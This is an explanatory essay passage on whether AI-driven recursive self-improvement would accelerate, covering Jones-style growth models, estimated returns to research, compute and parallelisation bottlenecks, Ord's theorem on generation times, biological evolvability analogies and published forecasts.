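An AI company trains few full-size models, and each generation takes months, so it can't train hundreds of them and keep the one that is best at making improvements. gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and cites outside estimates of three to four months for a large training run. By comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine completed a run of self-editing agents in about 16 hours.

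Researchers and agents can instead test many changes on small models and use the best ones in the next large model. This makes selection practical, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. The learned optimiser that outperformed Muon on small language models did worse than Muon on one with 1.3 billion weights. Small tests would also discard any algorithms that work only at large scale, a possibility Davidson raises.

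Selection is partly automated in most of the systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed. An automatic signal scores each change, and people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement is strongest where checks are most reliable, as with formal proofs. Companies should therefore find it easier to select for better coding than for better judgement about which research to pursue, and Chen and colleagues describe that judgement as the remaining bottleneck.

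Much of the selection for models that are good at improving AI may come from selection for present performance. Customers pay for models that write good code, and the same ability helps a model build its successor. Better folding spread among fluorescent proteins for a similar reason. An ability that helps only with AI research has no such commercial advantage, so it will spread only if the company tests for it.

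To test for selection on the learning process, the company has to compare how much different AI models contribute to their successors. It can record which model worked on each change, which a bacterial population can't do. But if all its researchers switch to the newest model, the company has no other model working under the same conditions to compare it with. If the next model is better, that might be due to the model that helped build it, the researchers or more computing power.

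Copying improvements between projects also separates them from the improver that produced them, much as recombination separates beneficial mutations from the mutator that produced them. For example, a better data filter can benefit every later model, whichever one the company uses as its improver.

Competition between companies is closer to lineage selection. Todd puts annual revenue growth at three to four times for OpenAI and ten times for Anthropic, and the faster-growing company can afford more computing power for its next generation. A company whose models were better at AI research could spread its approach this way, but revenue also depends on prices and what customers need. Methods also spread between companies. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted only until the same technique sped up Anthropic.

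## Growth models and forecasts of recursive self-improvement

Researchers can't yet use AI companies' records to separate the effect of AI's own work from the effect of more chips, data and staff. Economists instead assume how much AI contributes to research and how quickly improvements get harder to find, then calculate whether progress would speed up or slow down.

### The standard model

Most of these calculations build on a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology. For AI, A usually means algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing power it takes to get a given result. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

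increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is a researcher's basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A.

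When people do all the research, steady percentage growth in A requires a growing number of researchers. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ ÷ A^β, so it stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by that of L is then λ/β, which economists call the return to research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calculates this return for the United States from data collected by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, which gives a return of about 0.27. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research drives growth, but the supply of researchers depends on population, which is set outside the model.

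AI could supply the extra researchers. Suppose AI can do all of the research and its total computing power, C, is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. The equation becomes

increase in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Everything except A is now constant, so the exponent 1 + λ − β determines whether progress speeds up. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

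| | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | about 70 months | 120 months | about 363 months |

With an exponent of 1.2, the doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit within about 93 months, which is called a finite-time singularity. With an exponent of 0.7, A still grows by a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth keeps falling. Growth economists count only rising percentage growth as acceleration. By that standard, the simulated learners whose fitness grew as a power of time were slowing down.

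The AI systems doing research in this model grow in number but not in intelligence. Toby Ord (2026), in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore calls the result a labour explosion and suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

### Estimates of the return to research

Erdil and colleagues use *r* for the return to research, λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ otherwise. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the return is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. If λ is 0.15 and β is 0.1, the return is still 1.5, but the exponent is only 1.05, and ten doublings take about 103 months, compared with 70 in the first case.

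Historical data constrain the return much more tightly than they constrain λ or β. Productivity and research inputs have a correlation of 0.974 in the US data, which makes the two parameters hard to separate. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for this purpose, nearly seven decades of data provide about as much information as three independent years. Historical data might therefore indicate whether automated research would accelerate, but they are little help in estimating how fast.

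The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run to find such changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports a return to software R&D of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is normally distributed, the chance that the true value exceeds 1 is about 13%.

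The central estimates of the return were above 1 in four other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning. But each relied on a single growth rate for software efficiency and used the number of published authors to measure research effort. Counting only specialists in a new field also gives a lower return, because their number often grows much faster than the number of people doing related work. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find a substantial probability of a return above 1 for language models too, but consider the data weak and the models misspecified.

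The claim that ideas get harder to find also has critics. Bloom and colleagues studied individual products, and *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes an objection to generalising from them: when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs replace it with one with more room for improvement. OpenAI did something similar when it turned from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Estimates based on a single method could therefore overstate β for AI as a whole.

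A return below 1 in software wouldn't rule out acceleration either, because AI could also help design chips and earn money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback between sectors. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This counts as compounding only if the system is defined to include the chip industry and the wider economy.

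### How much of each gain reaches research

L = C × A assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the research labour AI can supply, but the increase might be smaller. Suppose that L grows as A^φ, where φ (phi) is the share of each proportional gain in efficiency that carries over into research. The exponent becomes 1 + φλ − β, so percentage growth accelerates only if φ times the return to research is greater than 1.

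In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition of this form and estimate each part. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Progress then accelerates only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, or about 15% per point.

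The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or a φ of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

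That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1. The table shows φ times the return for each combination. Progress accelerates if the result is above 1.

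| Productivity gain from AI | Return of 1 | Return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes. However, these are averages since February 2025, and a point gained now may add more to research than one gained then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

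Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model consists of two stages that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that stage, the total needed for training would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect brief growth spurts because AI is likely to help more with some parts of training than with others. They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI could rapidly get better at optimising code without improving as quickly at work that is harder to measure.

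### Limited computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while their computing power for experiments stays the same, many of them may have nothing useful to do.

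Economists describe this with a formula that combines labour L and experimental computing power E, both measured relative to today:

research effort = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ (rho) is negative, the scarcer input limits the total. As labour (L) grows without limit, research effort approaches 2^(−1/ρ) times today's level. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* lists these ceilings for several values of ρ. The middle column of this table adds the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour.

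| ρ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | none |

Estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times. Any ceiling eventually stops the feedback from AI labour, because φ falls to zero and the exponent to 1 − β. But a ceiling of 32 or 100 would allow a very large acceleration first. It is also unclear whether estimates from ordinary industries apply to AI research. A study of AI companies by Whitfill and Wu was inconclusive.

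The main disagreement is whether better AI would get more out of each experiment. If more efficient algorithms let experiments run on less compute, or better judgement makes them more informative, E effectively grows without more chips. Epoch AI cautions that software progress may not much reduce the compute experiments need, and notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because new hardware made new algorithms possible. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over research tasks fast enough.

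Algorithms may also depend on larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that most algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop raising capability once training runs stopped growing. But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected to have more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

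### Limits on working in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, some research has to happen in sequence. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of proposing, building and testing changes.

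In the standard model, λ allows for some wasted effort, but enough researchers could still produce any rate of progress. Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at once, which rises as technology for dividing and coordinating work improves. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research labour, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than research labour but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

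AI agents can share code and start with identical knowledge, so the switch from people to AI might raise the limit a great deal at once. But identical agents also share blind spots. Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed time to improve the training of a small language model and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### Why generation time matters

The growth equation assumes that every small improvement contributes to further research immediately. In practice, someone has to build and test an improved AI system before it can help develop the next one. Ord shows that this delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

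If A starts at 1 and increases at a rate of A², continuous feedback makes it infinite after one unit of time. If each turn of the feedback loop instead takes one unit, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth eventually outruns any exponential, but A stays finite because only finitely many steps fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

A can become infinite in finite time only if the steps get shorter. Ord's theorem says that this happens if and only if two conditions hold:

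- The durations of all the steps add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the steps add up to infinity.

The table applies the theorem to five cases, each with a first step of 12 months.

| Duration of step *n* | Gain at each step | Time for infinitely many steps | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | A² | infinite | No |
| 12/*n* months | A multiplies by 2^A | infinite | No |
| Half the previous step | 1 | 24 months | Yes |
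| 12/*n*^1.01 months | 1/*n* | about 101 years | Yes |
| Half the previous step | Half the previous gain | 24 months | No |

Whether a singularity occurs depends much more on how quickly the steps shorten than on how much each one adds. The second case has enormous gains but no singularity because its steps shorten slightly too slowly, while the fourth reaches infinity even though its gains are tiny and shrinking.

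Real steps can't shorten forever. Suppose A doubles at every step, and each step takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 12 months. Infinitely many steps would then fit into 120 months. If no step can take less than one month, the process reaches that minimum after about 110 months. Growth then stops accelerating and becomes exponential, with A doubling every month. Ord considers a sequence like this plausible, with growth eventually levelling off as A nears some upper limit.

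The minimum generation time depends on which part of the system improves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* notes that training new models involves the shortest delays and building chip factories the longest. An agent can rewrite its harness in seconds, which is why the experiments with self-editing agents had short generation times. But Ord expects gains from rewriting the harness to run out quickly if the model stays the same, and the gains in those experiments mostly slowed.

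Both of the theorem's conditions concern infinitely many steps, so no finite record of measurements can prove that a singularity is coming. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is accelerating, but it would never become infinite if that pattern continued. Some measures can also become infinite without anything remarkable happening. For example, an AI system's average time between failures becomes infinite if it stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, even if the tasks are easy.

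Progress could be fast even without a singularity. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

### What evolvability research adds

Growth models assume a value for φ, the share of each gain that carries over into research. Biology suggests that φ could be low, because selection can raise performance without raising the ability to improve. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling takes 12 months in every case. Ten doublings then take about 70 months if φ is 1, 167 months if it is 0.5, and 563 months if it is 0. The model predicts an explosion if φ is 1 and a slowdown at the two lower values.

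φ can even be negative in the short run. The *E. coli* strains that eventually lost in Lenski's experiment were fitter than the eventual winners at generation 500, but one of their mutations had made a later improvement almost worthless. Similarly, an AI developer could accept a change that raises an agent's score but makes its code harder to revise.

The limits that biologists have found affect different parts of the growth models.

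| Limit in biology | Equivalent in AI development | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection acts on present fitness | Tests measure task scores, not skill at improving AI | Lowers φ |
| Recombination separates a mutator from its mutations | Developers copy an improvement but not its improver | Lowers φ |
| Beneficial mutations compete | Parallel agents find overlapping improvements | Lowers λ |
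| The best mutations run out | The easiest improvements run out | Raises β |
| Drift hides small advantages | Random variation in test results hides small gains | Raises β |
| Fitness valleys block better designs | Better designs score worse at first | Lowers the upper limit on A |
| Organisms need time to reproduce | Training and testing take time | Sets a minimum generation time |

Testing alone could put an AI system on the borderline. Let A be the average number of tasks an agent completes per failure. When failures are ten times rarer, it takes about ten times as many tests to detect an improvement that removes a tenth of them. If testing is the only limit, the percentage growth of A is therefore proportional to the number of tests divided by A. This makes λ and β both equal to 1, so the return to research is also 1. Any other source of difficulty would push it lower.

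The power law that fits the fitness of Lenski's bacteria corresponds to a growth exponent of about −9.5, far below the 1 needed for acceleration. This exponent can't serve as an estimate for AI, because it depends on how one measures fitness and because bacteria do no research. But it does show that a process can keep producing improvements for 60,000 generations with very weak feedback.

Raising φ may also lengthen each generation. Testing the successors that improvers build takes longer than testing the improvers themselves, as the ignition test in AIDE² showed. Selecting for faster improvement could therefore slow progress at first.

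### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. These forecasts predate the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

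In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. That would fully automate AI research, but progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate. If the return to research is below 1, progress could jump when AI takes over the research and then slow down.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI reaching a high, roughly human level. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives higher odds of acceleration. It estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain it, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for greater chip production alone. The feedback loops with the best odds are also the slowest, since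 building factories takes years.

Part of the disagreement is about a parameter that nobody can yet measure and that has no historical analogue. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* studies automated AI research with a fixed amount of computing power and identifies this parameter as probably the most important unknown. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the study of chess software, differ most from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in their intuitions about this parameter.
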